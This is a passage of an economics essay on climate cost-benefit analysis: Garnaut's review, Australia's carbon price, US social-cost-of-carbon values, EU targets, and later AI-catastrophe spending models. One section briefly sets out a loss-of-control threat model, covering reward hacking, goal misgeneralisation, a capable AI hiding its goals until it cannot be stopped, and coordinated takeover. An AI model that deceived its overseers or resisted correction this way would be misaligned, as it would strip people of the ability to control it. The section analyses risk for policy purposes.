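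He had a good reason for refusing to use share market returns for that judgement. In *The Garnaut Review 2011* (Garnaut, 2011), he describes telling a parliamentary committee that with such a rate, a policy could pass the test even if it made humanity extinct in fifty years. A rough calculation supports this. If shares return 7 per cent and the economy grows by 3 per cent, all income after the first fifty years is only 14 per cent of total present value, so a policy that raised income by 16 per cent until then would outweigh the loss from extinction.

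### The Productivity Commission's criticisms

Eight months before Garnaut reported, staff at the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, published a critique of Stern's methods. It began as an internal memo, and they released it because Garnaut's review was under way. In *The Stern Review: an assessment of its methodology*, Baker, Barker, Johnston and colleagues (2008) credited Stern's team with taking unlikely catastrophes seriously and covering more kinds of damage than most earlier studies. But they thought the team's value judgements had helped produce unusually high estimates of damage and unusually low estimates of the cost of cutting emissions, and that the team should have shown decision makers the results under other assumptions.

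Energy News Bulletin's *Stern questions being asked* reported further complaints that Stern's team had based its results on a single high-emissions scenario and that some of its headlines were more assertive than the evidence justified. Christine Milne, a Greens senator, replied that recent science had made even that scenario look conservative. The economist John Quiggin thought the paper was balanced, and in *Reviewing the Stern Review* (Quiggin, 2008) he argued that later debate had, if anything, shown Stern to be too cautious.

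Garnaut's clearest improvement was to separate what he had measured from what he had judged, so a reader who disagreed about the value of the reef or the risk of disaster could see how much of the case depended on that judgement. He also published estimates of the benefits that fell just short of the costs this century, which made it hard to accuse him of setting up his model to favour action.

Garnaut only partly answered the critics of Stern's discounting. He tested two values of η, as Dasgupta might have wanted, but no δ above 0.05 per cent. The higher of his two discount rates, 2.7 per cent, was still well below the 4 to 5.5 per cent Nordhaus was using.

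On emissions, Garnaut moved further from what the staff had asked for. He replaced Stern's high scenario with a higher one, comparable to the IPCC's most pessimistic. Garnaut (2009) explained that growth in China and other Asian countries had been faster, and more dependent on coal, than the usual scenarios assumed. This made mitigation more urgent and more expensive. The evidence supported him at the time, but global emissions have since grown much more slowly than in his scenario. Actual emissions are an imperfect test because he was describing a world without climate policy, but his forecast of more than 5°C by 2100 now looks much too high.

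### From the trading bills to the carbon price

Both main parties promised an emissions trading scheme at the 2007 election. Garnaut recommended one with no free permits after a transition period and at least half the revenue going to low-income households. He proposed a starting price of A$20 a tonne from 2010, rising by 4 per cent a year on top of inflation, according to Crikey's *Garnaut's target so low the sea level will rise above it* (2008). Under his proposal, Australia would cut its emissions between 2000 and 2020 by 25 per cent if the world agreed on 450 ppm, 10 per cent if it agreed on 550 ppm, and 5 per cent if there was no agreement.

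Rudd's government adopted the 5 per cent minimum and later the conditional 25 per cent, but offered many free permits to industries that competed with foreign producers. The Senate rejected its trading bills in August and December 2009. Malcolm Turnbull, the leader of the conservative opposition, had agreed to support an amended version. The day before the second defeat, his party replaced him by a single vote with Tony Abbott, who opposed it. The Greens voted against the bills, which they considered too weak. Two of Turnbull's colleagues voted for the bill in December, and it would have passed if the five Greens senators had also voted for it.

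The Copenhagen climate conference then failed to produce the binding agreement Garnaut had hoped for, and Rudd postponed the scheme in April 2010. Before the August election, his successor, Julia Gillard, promised there would be no carbon tax under her government. She lost her majority and needed the Greens and independents, who wanted a carbon price, to stay in power.

The Copenhagen conference had produced only voluntary pledges, but Garnaut's 2011 update noted that China had promised to cut its emissions per unit of output by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020, more than the 35 per cent he had thought a 450 ppm agreement would require. The update recommended a fixed carbon price of A$26 for three years, followed by emissions trading. The price would raise about A$11.5 billion in the first year. Quiggin (2011), in *Garnaut summary and responses*, reported that about 60 per cent of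 the revenue would go to households through tax cuts and higher benefits.

Parliament passed the Clean Energy Act in November 2011. The carbon price began in July 2012 at A$23 a tonne, roughly what Garnaut's original A$20 would have reached by then. Emissions trading was due to replace the fixed price three years later. The government followed Garnaut's advice on the fixed price and on helping households, and it adopted the 80 per cent cut in emissions by 2050 he had recommended in 2008.

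### What the price did to emissions

The carbon price covered about 60 per cent of Australia's emissions, and power stations were the largest group of payers. In the two years it was in force, emissions from the main electricity market, which serves the eastern and southern states, were about 8 per cent lower than in the two years before. Much of that fall would have happened anyway, because factories were closing and households were installing solar panels. In 2014 Marianna O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo estimated that the price itself had cut emissions from electricity by 11 to 17 million tonnes over the two years, or about 3 to 5 per cent of the sector's emissions and 1 to 1.6 per cent of Australia's total.

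This effect is modest, but two years is a short time to judge a policy meant to change what kind of power stations companies build. Before the price took effect, Abbott had already promised to repeal it, so investors had little reason to plan around it. Part of the reduction was temporary, because hydroelectric companies ran down their reservoirs to sell more power while the price made it profitable.

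### Why Parliament repealed it

Abbott won the election of September 2013 after campaigning to "axe the tax", and Parliament repealed the carbon price on 17 July 2014. Party competition best explains the repeal. Britain's main parties were trying to outdo one another on climate policy when the Climate Change Act passed, whereas the agreement between Australia's parties collapsed before a carbon pricing law had passed. Abbott became leader by opposing carbon pricing two and a half years before the price took effect, so its effects cannot explain his party's change of mind.

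Electricity bills help explain why his campaign worked. Household electricity prices rose by about 70 per cent after inflation between mid-2007 and the end of 2012, mostly because companies had spent heavily on poles and wires. The carbon price added roughly 10 per cent to bills in July 2012, and its opponents could easily blame it for the rest of the increase. Households received compensation through tax cuts and benefit payments, which were much harder to connect with the policy.

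The design made the carbon price harder to defend. The price was fixed for three years, which made it look like a tax, and Gillard had promised not to introduce one. By 2013 it was also several times higher than the price of a permit in Europe. But design cannot be the main reason the policy failed, since Rudd's bills provided for trading after only one year at a fixed price, and they failed too. The new public bank for clean energy and the agency that funds renewable technology, both part of Gillard's programme, survived. This fits Lockwood's argument that a policy lasts when identifiable groups would lose from its repeal.

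Garnaut himself blamed business lobbying, saying in his 2010 lecture that private interests had prevailed over well-developed community views. He was defending his own proposals, but the free permits in both schemes show that industry had considerable influence. He also repeated a complaint by Martin Parkinson, head of the climate department, that economists' squabbles over details of the trading scheme had obscured their agreement that a carbon price was better than regulation.

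The official modelling gave ministers little help in arguing for action. Australian Treasury's *Context for Reducing Emissions*, part of its 2008 modelling report, explains that it covers the costs of cutting emissions but not the benefits. Australian Treasury's *Framework for analysis* describes the same limit in the modelling of Gillard's price. Even the cost estimates were disputed. A Parliament of Australia report quotes the economist Brian Fisher's view that the Treasury had seriously underestimated the difficulties for exporters and power companies. Voters therefore heard a lot about what the policy would cost them but had only Garnaut's judgement that the benefits were larger.

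Garnaut recommended a carbon price, a set of emissions targets and a plan for using the revenue, and the government adopted much of each. But his proposals offered voters no benefit they would notice before the next election. He expected mitigation to raise the growth of Australian incomes only in the second half of the century, and only if other countries also acted. Opponents could therefore accept his whole analysis and still argue that Australia should wait for other countries, particularly after the Copenhagen climate summit.

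Abbott's government replaced the carbon price with a fund that paid companies to cut emissions. Since July 2023 a Labor government has lowered the emissions limits of the largest industrial sites by 4.9 per cent a year and let them trade credits. This has restored a carbon price for part of the economy.

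## What the United States and the European Union took from the argument

The United States Congress has never passed a national carbon price like Australia's. American officials instead added an estimate of climate damage to the procedures for assessing new regulations, which successive presidents have raised, cut and finally withdrawn. The European Union based its targets on a limit to warming and has since made them stricter.

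### The first reactions in Washington

In March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to four senators that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions limits for rich countries. He said it exempted 80 per cent of the world and would seriously harm the American economy. Nordhaus could find no economic analysis published with the letter. The administration published an analysis almost a year later, which suggested that the treaty was costly but did not show that binding limits were a mistake. Nordhaus contrasted this with the British government's publication of a comprehensive study, and thought no two climate policies were further apart than the American and British ones.

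This flatters Britain a little, since its goal of a 60 per cent cut was also older than the economic study.

The White House welcomed the Stern Review as a contribution to knowledge but did not respond to its recommendations, according to The Irish Times' *Report not expected to shift White House climate policy*. Its environmental council said the government had already produced "an abundance of economic analysis", in a statement quoted by Daily Kos (2006). Samuel Thernstrom, a former spokesman for the council, thought Stern's team had failed to acknowledge much of the uncertainty and doubted that Stern could change minds in Washington. Eileen Claussen, who ran a climate think tank, was more hopeful because opponents mostly argued about the cost of action, and Stern could reply with the cost of inaction. But she still expected no significant policy change before 2010 unless Congress forced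 one.

### Stern before the Senate

Stern testified to the US Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources on 13 February 2007, three months after the Democrats had won control of Congress (transcript in *Economics of Climate Change*, 2007). Jeff Bingaman, the committee's Democratic chairman, said that senators had resisted climate laws because they doubted the science and feared the cost. He thought the IPCC's new report had largely dealt with the doubts and that, because of the Review, people were also considering the cost of inaction.

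Pete Domenici, the senior Republican, said Stern's discounting was "probably not something we're going to take seriously in terms of a bill". He worried more about China and India, an objection that no change in the discount rate could have met. China's coal use had grown by 14 per cent in each of the previous two years, and he argued that American limits would achieve nothing for the climate unless both countries joined in.

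Two economists who had criticised the Review also testified, and both wanted the United States to act. Yohe reported that a discount rate of 3 per cent would reduce the Review's lowest headline estimate of the loss from 5.3 to 1.6 per cent of consumption. He asked senators to leave the dispute over discounting to economists and concentrate on what to do first.

Yohe suggested a tax of $15 per tonne of carbon dioxide, rising at the rate of interest. Power companies would prefer gas to coal once the tax reached about $30. If it rose by 5 per cent a year, it would reach that level in 2021, early enough to influence companies that were designing plants in 2007. The $7 charge in Bingaman's draft bill would not reach it until 2036. Yohe needed no estimate of climate damage for this argument.

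Henry Jacoby of MIT thought Stern's team should have stated how much of the loss came from damage 200 or more years ahead. In his written testimony, *Interpreting the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he also said he would have kept extreme risks out of the monetary total. He wanted a starting price close to the $15 that traders expected for European permits. On China and India, his conclusion was the opposite of Domenici's. He thought other large emitters would not negotiate seriously until the United States did more.

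In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed an emissions trading bill by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. The recession and the Senate's requirement of 60 votes to end debate probably did more to stop the bill than doubts about Stern's economics.

### An official price for climate damage

American officials began to put a value on climate damage largely because of a court case. In November 2007 a federal appeals court rejected fuel economy standards for light trucks because officials had given no value to the carbon dioxide emissions the standards would prevent. The judges said that value was "certainly not zero". The Obama administration then set up a group from several agencies, which in 2010 published a central value of $21 for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted that year.

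The group averaged the results of three models: the Review's PAGE2002, Nordhaus's DICE and Tol's FUND. With the same growth scenarios and a discount rate of 3 per cent, PAGE2002 gave about $30 per tonne, DICE $28 and FUND $6. The closeness of the PAGE2002 and DICE figures supports Nordhaus's view that discounting explained most of the Review's high figure. The group cited the Review's ethical case for a low δ but rejected its discounting, because it found rates as low as 1.4 per cent hard to justify.

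The table gives the main official values for a tonne emitted in 2020, in roughly 2020 prices.

| Year set | Damage counted | Discount rate | Value per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Worldwide | 3% | $32 |
| 2013, with later corrections | Worldwide | 3% | $51 |
| 2017 | United States only | 3% | $7 |
| 2017 | United States only | 7% | $1 |
| 2021 | Worldwide | 3% | $51 |
| 2023 | Worldwide | 2% | $190 |

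The rise in 2013 came from newer versions of the three models, including one in which Hope assumed less successful adaptation. The group kept the discount rate at 3 per cent.

The first Trump administration disbanded the group in 2017 and counted only damage inside the United States, which cut the value to about a seventh. Following White House guidance from 2003, it also reported results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent, and the value at 7 per cent was about a seventh of the value at 3. The choice of whose losses to count therefore mattered about as much as the discount rate.

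The Biden administration restored the worldwide value of $51 in 2021, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised it to $190 in December 2023. Both sets of estimates include a figure at a 2.5 per cent discount rate, so the increase can be split into three steps.

1. Lowering the rate from 3 to 2.5 per cent in the older models raises the value from $51 to $76.
2. Switching to the new models at 2.5 per cent raises it to $120.
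3. Lowering the rate to 2 per cent raises it to $190.

Discounting accounts for $95 of the $139 increase, or just over two-thirds. The split is approximate because the EPA let its discount rates vary with economic growth, and the second step therefore includes a little of the effect of discounting.

The EPA based its 2 per cent rate on the return on government bonds after inflation, which had fallen a long way since 2003, rather than on Stern's ethics. It then chose values of δ and η that fitted this rate, 0.2 per cent and 1.24, compared with the Review's 0.1 per cent and 1. The market approach that Nordhaus and Weitzman recommended had therefore led officials close to Stern's values. Barrage and Nordhaus also used market data, but their allowance for risk gave them a much higher rate. Much of the present disagreement among those who use market rates is therefore about whether emissions cuts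 are more like a safe bond or a risky share.

### The withdrawal since 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump signed an order that disbanded the group again and withdrew its guidance. In May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies how to apply the order in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025). He wrote that the government would no longer maintain a uniform estimate and that he expected agencies to need a money value for emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. If a law did require one, they were to follow the 2003 guidance and normally count only domestic effects. Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that this revoked the $190 figure.

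Clark argued that the uncertainties were too great. He listed eight, from whether emissions were changing the climate to which discount rate to use, and thought that comparing such uncertain figures with firmer costs would mislead the public. The estimates are uncertain, but an agency that leaves climate damage out of its total in effect values it at zero, which is hard to defend as a best guess. In the Review's model, uncertainty made the expected loss larger. Michael Greenstone, an economist who had helped lead the original group, told Friedman, a *New York Times* reporter, that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

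The EPA soon applied the new approach, proposing in June 2025 to repeal carbon limits for power plants without putting a value on the extra climate damage (Chemnick, 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). On 12 February 2026 the administration revoked the "endangerment finding", the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten human health. The finding had created the legal duty to regulate these gases, and opponents were expected to challenge the repeal in court (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026, *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*).

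Trump said the repeal, which also ended emissions standards for vehicles, would save Americans $1.3 trillion. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026) found that the administration's own analyses also showed costs, from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $1.4 trillion. At the top of that range, the costs would exceed the savings Trump cited. In August, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that ending the vehicle standards would cost Americans more than $700 billion over 25 years.

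In late 2026 the federal government has no general official value for a tonne of carbon dioxide. By 1 October the EPA had issued its rule repealing part of the power plant standards (GAO, *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*). Some states still refer to the social cost of carbon. In October, Pope (2026) reported in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* that the Virginia governor's new energy plan did so.

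### The European Union started from a temperature

European environment ministers decided in 1996 that the world should not warm more than 2°C above its pre-industrial level. In March 2005 the Union's leaders suggested that rich countries consider emissions cuts of 15 to 30 per cent by 2020. In March 2007 they promised to cut the Union's own emissions to 20 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020, and offered 30 per cent if other rich countries made similar efforts. They also agreed to get 20 per cent of the Union's energy from renewable sources.

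The European Commission, which proposes the Union's laws, had explained the reasoning in January 2007. To have about an even chance of staying below 2°C, the world would have to hold greenhouse gases near 450 ppm CO2e, the bottom of Stern's range. Global emissions would have to fall to about half their 1990 level by 2050, and rich countries would have to begin cutting before the others. The Commission checked only that the limit was affordable, and did not look for the level of warming at which the cost of another cut equals its benefit. It estimated that the necessary investment would slow world growth by 0.19 percentage points a year until 2030. If the slowdown began in 2013, world output in 2030 would be about 3 per cent lower, three times Stern's figure but for a stricter target.

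The Review probably gave supporters of the European targets a useful argument without changing the targets much. The Commission's paper cited it on the cost of failing to act, and Stern lists the Commission among the institutions his team visited. He told the Senate that European policy had "accelerated significantly in the last few months", citing the January proposals and the Commission's decision to make several countries issue fewer permits than they had planned. But the 2°C limit was ten years old by then, and the cuts that leaders chose in 2007 were within the range they had suggested in 2005.

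Basing policy on a target allowed the price of permits to fall far below almost any estimate of the damage from emissions, including the American one. After the 2008 financial crisis, factories produced less and needed fewer permits, and by 2013 a permit cost less than €5 per tonne. The Union was still on course for its target and took years to tighten the supply. It has since adopted targets of cutting emissions by 55 per cent by 2030 and 90 per cent by 2040, although countries may use foreign credits for a small part of the 2040 target.

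### China and India

Stern answered Domenici's complaint about China and India by describing what he had seen there. China planned to use 20 per cent less energy per unit of output by 2010 and had begun to tax exports of steel, aluminium and cement. India was planning more efficient coal plants and more renewable energy.

Both governments acted, but these examples are poor evidence of the Review's influence. China adopted its energy goal in March 2006, seven months before the Review came out, and both countries had other reasons to save fuel. China almost met the goal, yet its emissions grew by more than a third between 2005 and 2010 because its economy grew so fast.

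India's main public commitment was about fairness. In June 2007 Prime Minister Manmohan Singh promised that India's emissions per person would never exceed those of rich countries. The Review's headline comparison does not settle who should pay for the cuts, the question that mattered most to a poor country with low emissions. Stern agreed that developing countries should not bear the full cost of their own cuts, but he and his team could not commit rich countries to paying.

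### How easy is a damage estimate to reverse?

The American record partly supports the idea that a government can reverse a policy based on damage estimates by changing one parameter. In 2017 officials cut the estimate to a seventh by changing whose losses they counted, then to a seventh of that by changing the discount rate, without any new evidence about the climate. But in 2025 officials withdrew the estimate instead of changing a parameter. The EPA also dropped its criticisms of climate science from the final repeal of the endangerment finding and relied on legal arguments alone, according to E&E News' *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*.

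The law behind a policy seems to matter more than the method used to justify it. Congress never required a social cost of carbon, so a president could abolish it alone. Weakening the European target would require the agreement of most of the Union's governments and its parliament. Australia's carbon price was also set in law, but a single election led to its repeal. Britain gave up its damage-based shadow price within two years, but officials replaced it with higher values. Damage estimates do have a particular weakness, because officials can lower them through technical choices that few voters notice, whereas everyone can see a target fall from 55 to 40 per cent.

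The US social cost of carbon may also have changed fewer decisions than the fight over it suggests. In a 2015 study of all major federal regulations since 2008, the economists Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz found that including a value for carbon dioxide seldom affected whether a regulation looked better than doing nothing.

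## Cost-benefit arguments about AI catastrophe and how far they depend on discounting

Discounting dominated the dispute over the Stern Review because most of the damage in its model fell after 2200. Many researchers who fear an AI catastrophe think it could happen within ten or twenty years. Most of the victims would then be people alive today, so some economists have argued for heavy spending on prevention without taking a position on what we owe future generations.

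### How AI could cause a catastrophe

The warnings describe two main dangers. The first is misuse. Stanford economist Charles Jones gives the example of people using AI to design a virus ten times as deadly as smallpox (Jones, 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). The second is that people lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain how this might happen.

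1. Developers train an AI system by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, and it is hard to find a measure that captures what they really want. One system learned to pause Tetris for ever, because a paused game cannot be lost.
2. A system can also learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. In one video game, the coin that ended each level was always on the far right. When the developers moved the coin, the system still went right.
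3. A far more capable system might work out that people would change it or switch it off if they knew its real goal. It would then have a reason to behave well until they could no longer stop it.
4. Enough such systems, acting together, could defeat any human response.

Researchers have observed the first two steps many times, in cases that did little harm, but the last two are predictions. Shulman and Thornley add that companies and countries racing to build powerful AI may cut corners on safety, and that the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead first.

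Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. His own calculations mostly assume 1 per cent.

### A calculation for people now alive

Governments already use the value of a statistical life to decide whether to make a road safer, and Weitzman wanted to adapt it to the end of civilisation. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, about the figure American agencies use.

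If AI carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, and a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000, to each American. That is more than a year's income, since GDP per head is about $85,000. Spread over the ten or twenty years before the danger arrives, it comes to between 6 and 12 per cent of income a year. This calculation gives no weight to people not yet born.

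The result depends on the official value of life, which varies between countries. Britain's transport department values preventing a road death at between £2 million and £2.5 million. One per cent of that is still a little over half of British GDP per head. The calculation also assumes that the money would remove the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do.

Jones therefore built a model in which spending removes only part of the risk. If s is the share of income spent on prevention, the best choice satisfies

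s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by one year's consumption, which is about 180 for an average American. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1 per cent for the risk, multiplying the three together gives 1.8 per cent, so a country should spend nearly 2 per cent of its income on reducing the risk.

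In the full model, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In his main case, Jones assumes that the danger is ten years away, that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. If money can remove at most a fifth of the risk, the best level of spending falls to 5.9 per cent of GDP a year.

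Because he was unsure of these numbers, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, much as Stern's team had done with PAGE2002. The average optimal spending was 8.1 per cent of GDP. In about two-thirds of the runs, spending at least 1 per cent was justified, but in a third no spending was, because the risk was too small or the money would reduce it too little.

Jones compares these sums with the roughly 4 per cent of GDP that Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. The comparison shows that people will accept large losses to avoid a visible danger, though Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount. In January 2026 he told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right amount for AI was.

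### A test that governments already use

Shulman and Thornley asked whether a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would pass the standard US cost-benefit test for public spending. They used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. On these estimates, if the combined risk is spread evenly over the century, each American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade.

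Shulman and Thornley expected the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest official figure they found, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assumed that the government pays the full cost at once and that the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounted at 7 per cent, the highest rate American agencies used, the benefit is still worth $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to people already alive.

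The benefits are more than 20 times the costs under the assumptions they thought more realistic, which include a 0.5-point cut in risk and a 3 per cent discount rate.

Most of the money in this package would go to preventing pandemics, and only about $10 billion to AI. On the cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. This is a much easier standard to meet than the one for Jones's larger sums, because it covers only the first dollars spent, which are probably the most useful.

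### Why timing matters so much

The table shows the present value of £1 of damage at Stern's discount rate and at the 6 per cent implied by Weitzman's "trio of twos".

| Years until the damage | At 1.4% | At 6% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93p | 74p | 1.3 |
| 10 | 87p | 55p | 1.6 |
| 25 | 70p | 22p | 3.2 |
| 50 | 50p | 5p | 10 |
| 100 | 25p | 0.25p | 100 |

Two people whose valuations of damage in 2106 differed a hundredfold because of their discount rates would differ by a factor of only 1.6 on damage ten years away. In the example of the 1 per cent risk, if the danger is ten years off, the $100,000 becomes $87,000 at the lower rate and $55,000 at the higher one.

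Jones discounted the future at only 1 per cent a year. Repeating his calculation at 6 per cent, with everything else unchanged, gives the following shares of GDP.

| Years until the danger | Best yearly spending at 1% | Best yearly spending at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 10.6% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 4.2% |

A 6 per cent discount rate is a severe test of the case for spending. People will pay more to protect their lives as they get richer, which offsets part of the discount for growth, and the official value of life already reflects how people discount their own later years. Even so, the 6 per cent rate cuts the recommended spending by only a third when the danger is ten years away, though it cuts well over half when the danger is twenty years away.

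How soon AI could cause a catastrophe depends partly on when it becomes capable enough, and forecasters disagree about when that will be. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the contributors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies slowed development substantially. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

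The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), which asked when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before some of the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecast had appeared. Neither group was predicting a catastrophe, which could come years after such systems arrive or not at all.

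The timing of the danger matters for Shulman and Thornley's test. On their most cautious assumptions, the package passes at a 7 per cent discount rate if the benefit arrives within 17 years. The limit is 39 years at 3 per cent and 83 years at Stern's rate. The choice between these rates therefore hardly matters if the AI Futures Project is roughly right, but it can decide whether the package passes if the danger arrives around 2050.

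### Where discounting comes back

A catastrophe a century away would kill almost nobody now alive, so an argument that counts only the present generation gives almost no reason to prevent it, whatever the discount rate. A case for preventing it has to count future people, and so has to decide how much to discount their welfare, which is the question that divided Stern and Nordhaus.

Discounting also matters for a nearby danger if the analysis includes everyone whom extinction would prevent from living. Suppose population stays constant, a year of life is equally valuable whenever someone lives it, and people now alive have forty years left on average. Including future generations then makes the loss about 25 times as large as the loss to people now alive if pure time preference (δ) is 0.1 per cent, as in the Review, but less than twice as large if δ is 2 per cent. In Jones's main case, optimal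 spending on reducing the risk would rise from 15.8 per cent of GDP to about half of GDP with δ at 0.1 per cent, and to about 20 per cent with δ at 2 per cent.

Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government could not follow advice of the second kind, because most voters would refuse to make such sacrifices for people who might never exist. They recommend the ordinary test instead, and believe it would reduce the risk by almost as much. This is plausible while governments spend little, since the cheapest measures pass either test, but less plausible once those measures are in place and the next ones are expensive.

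Discounting can also return through the benefits of AI. Jones examined these in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that appeared in a journal the following year. He supposed that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a yearly risk p of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

p × v ≤ g

Here g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, which is about 6 in the United States today. If p is 1 per cent, the expected loss from a year of AI is equivalent to 6 per cent of consumption. This is less than the 10 per cent that AI adds to consumption, so it is worth continuing. If p is 2 per cent, the loss rises to 12 per cent and society should stop at once.

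Time preference has no effect on this choice, because Jones assumed that all the growth and danger happen immediately. The elasticity of marginal utility (η) has a very large effect, because it determines how fast life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption as people get richer. The next table shows the best policy when p is 1 per cent.

| η | Years of using AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
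|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With the η that Stern's team used, society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for great wealth. Dasgupta's higher η usually weakened the case for early action on climate, but it strengthens the case for caution about AI because extra wealth is worth less to people who are already rich.

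In Jones's second model, the benefits are spread over time and the risk is taken once, at the start. AI can also improve medicine enough to cut the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. The table applies his formula with η at 2 and growth of 10 per cent. The net discount rate is the rate at which society discounts future welfare minus the birth rate, so it is negative when the birth rate is higher.

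| Net discount rate | Highest acceptable risk, lifespans unchanged | Highest acceptable risk, lifespans doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.7% | 18% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 29% |
| −0.45% | 2.4% | 91% |

Caring more about the future makes society more careful if AI only makes people richer, because there is more to lose, but far more willing to risk catastrophe if AI also lengthens lives. The bottom right figure depends on the extreme assumption that longer lives make the population grow for ever, with every additional person counted as a gain. Even so, the reversal shows that a low discount rate, which favoured emissions cuts in the Review, does not automatically favour caution about AI.

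Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also included large benefits, assuming that safe AI would raise growth to 30 per cent a year. Discounting the future at 3 per cent, they found that society should give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. They called the present underinvestment in safety "colossal". Their estimate is high partly because a catastrophe would destroy the rich future they assume, so it depends partly on optimism about AI.

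### What a delay would cost

Jones's gamble has only two options, using AI now or never, and he acknowledged that it might be better to wait while researchers make it safer. The table uses his second model to give the reduction in extinction risk that would justify waiting one year, again with η at 2 and assuming the initial risk is fairly small.

| Net discount rate | Lifespans unchanged | Lifespans doubled |
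|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.34 points | 0.81 points |
| 1% | 0.20 points | 0.65 points |
| −0.45% | 0.06 points | 0.51 points |

If AI would halve the death rate, about 0.5 per cent of the population would die in each year of delay who would otherwise have lived. A year's delay is therefore justified only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least that much, and the discount rate changes this threshold only modestly. If AI would bring only wealth, the discount rate can change the required reduction about sixfold, but the reduction is always small.

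A year's delay therefore looks worthwhile if it lets researchers cut a 5 per cent risk to 4 per cent, but not if it cuts a 1 per cent risk to 0.9 per cent and postpones a medical revolution. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that extends Jones's model, studied pauses directly. Its August 2025 version, which corrected an error in the code, found that some pause was best under certain assumptions.

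A delay may also achieve nothing if only one company or country stops. The same problem weakened the case for Australia's carbon price. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimates, it would cost the United States more than it would be worth to Americans. A group of countries could still sensibly share the cost.

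Economists turned to this problem in 2026. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a paper on how much computing power should go to safety work, cites several new studies, including *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh and three papers by Li Gan on the pace of development. One of Gan's papers covers risk ceilings and deadlines, and another covers verifying agreements to hold back. These subjects are closer to arms control than to discounting.

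### The dispute over the probabilities

Raising the discount rate from 1 to 6 per cent lowers Jones's recommended spending by a third when the danger is ten years away. But with his other assumptions unchanged, the recommended spending falls to zero if the risk over the decade is below about 0.24 per cent at the lower discount rate, or 0.38 per cent at the higher one.

Some careful forecasters think the risk is below both thresholds. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, those estimates imply about 0.05 and 0.4 per cent a decade. Under Jones's formula, the first estimate would justify no spending. The second would justify spending between 5 and 6 per cent of GDP at his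 own discount rate, but almost nothing at a discount rate of 6 per cent. So discounting can still change the answer, but only if the estimated risk is close to the threshold.

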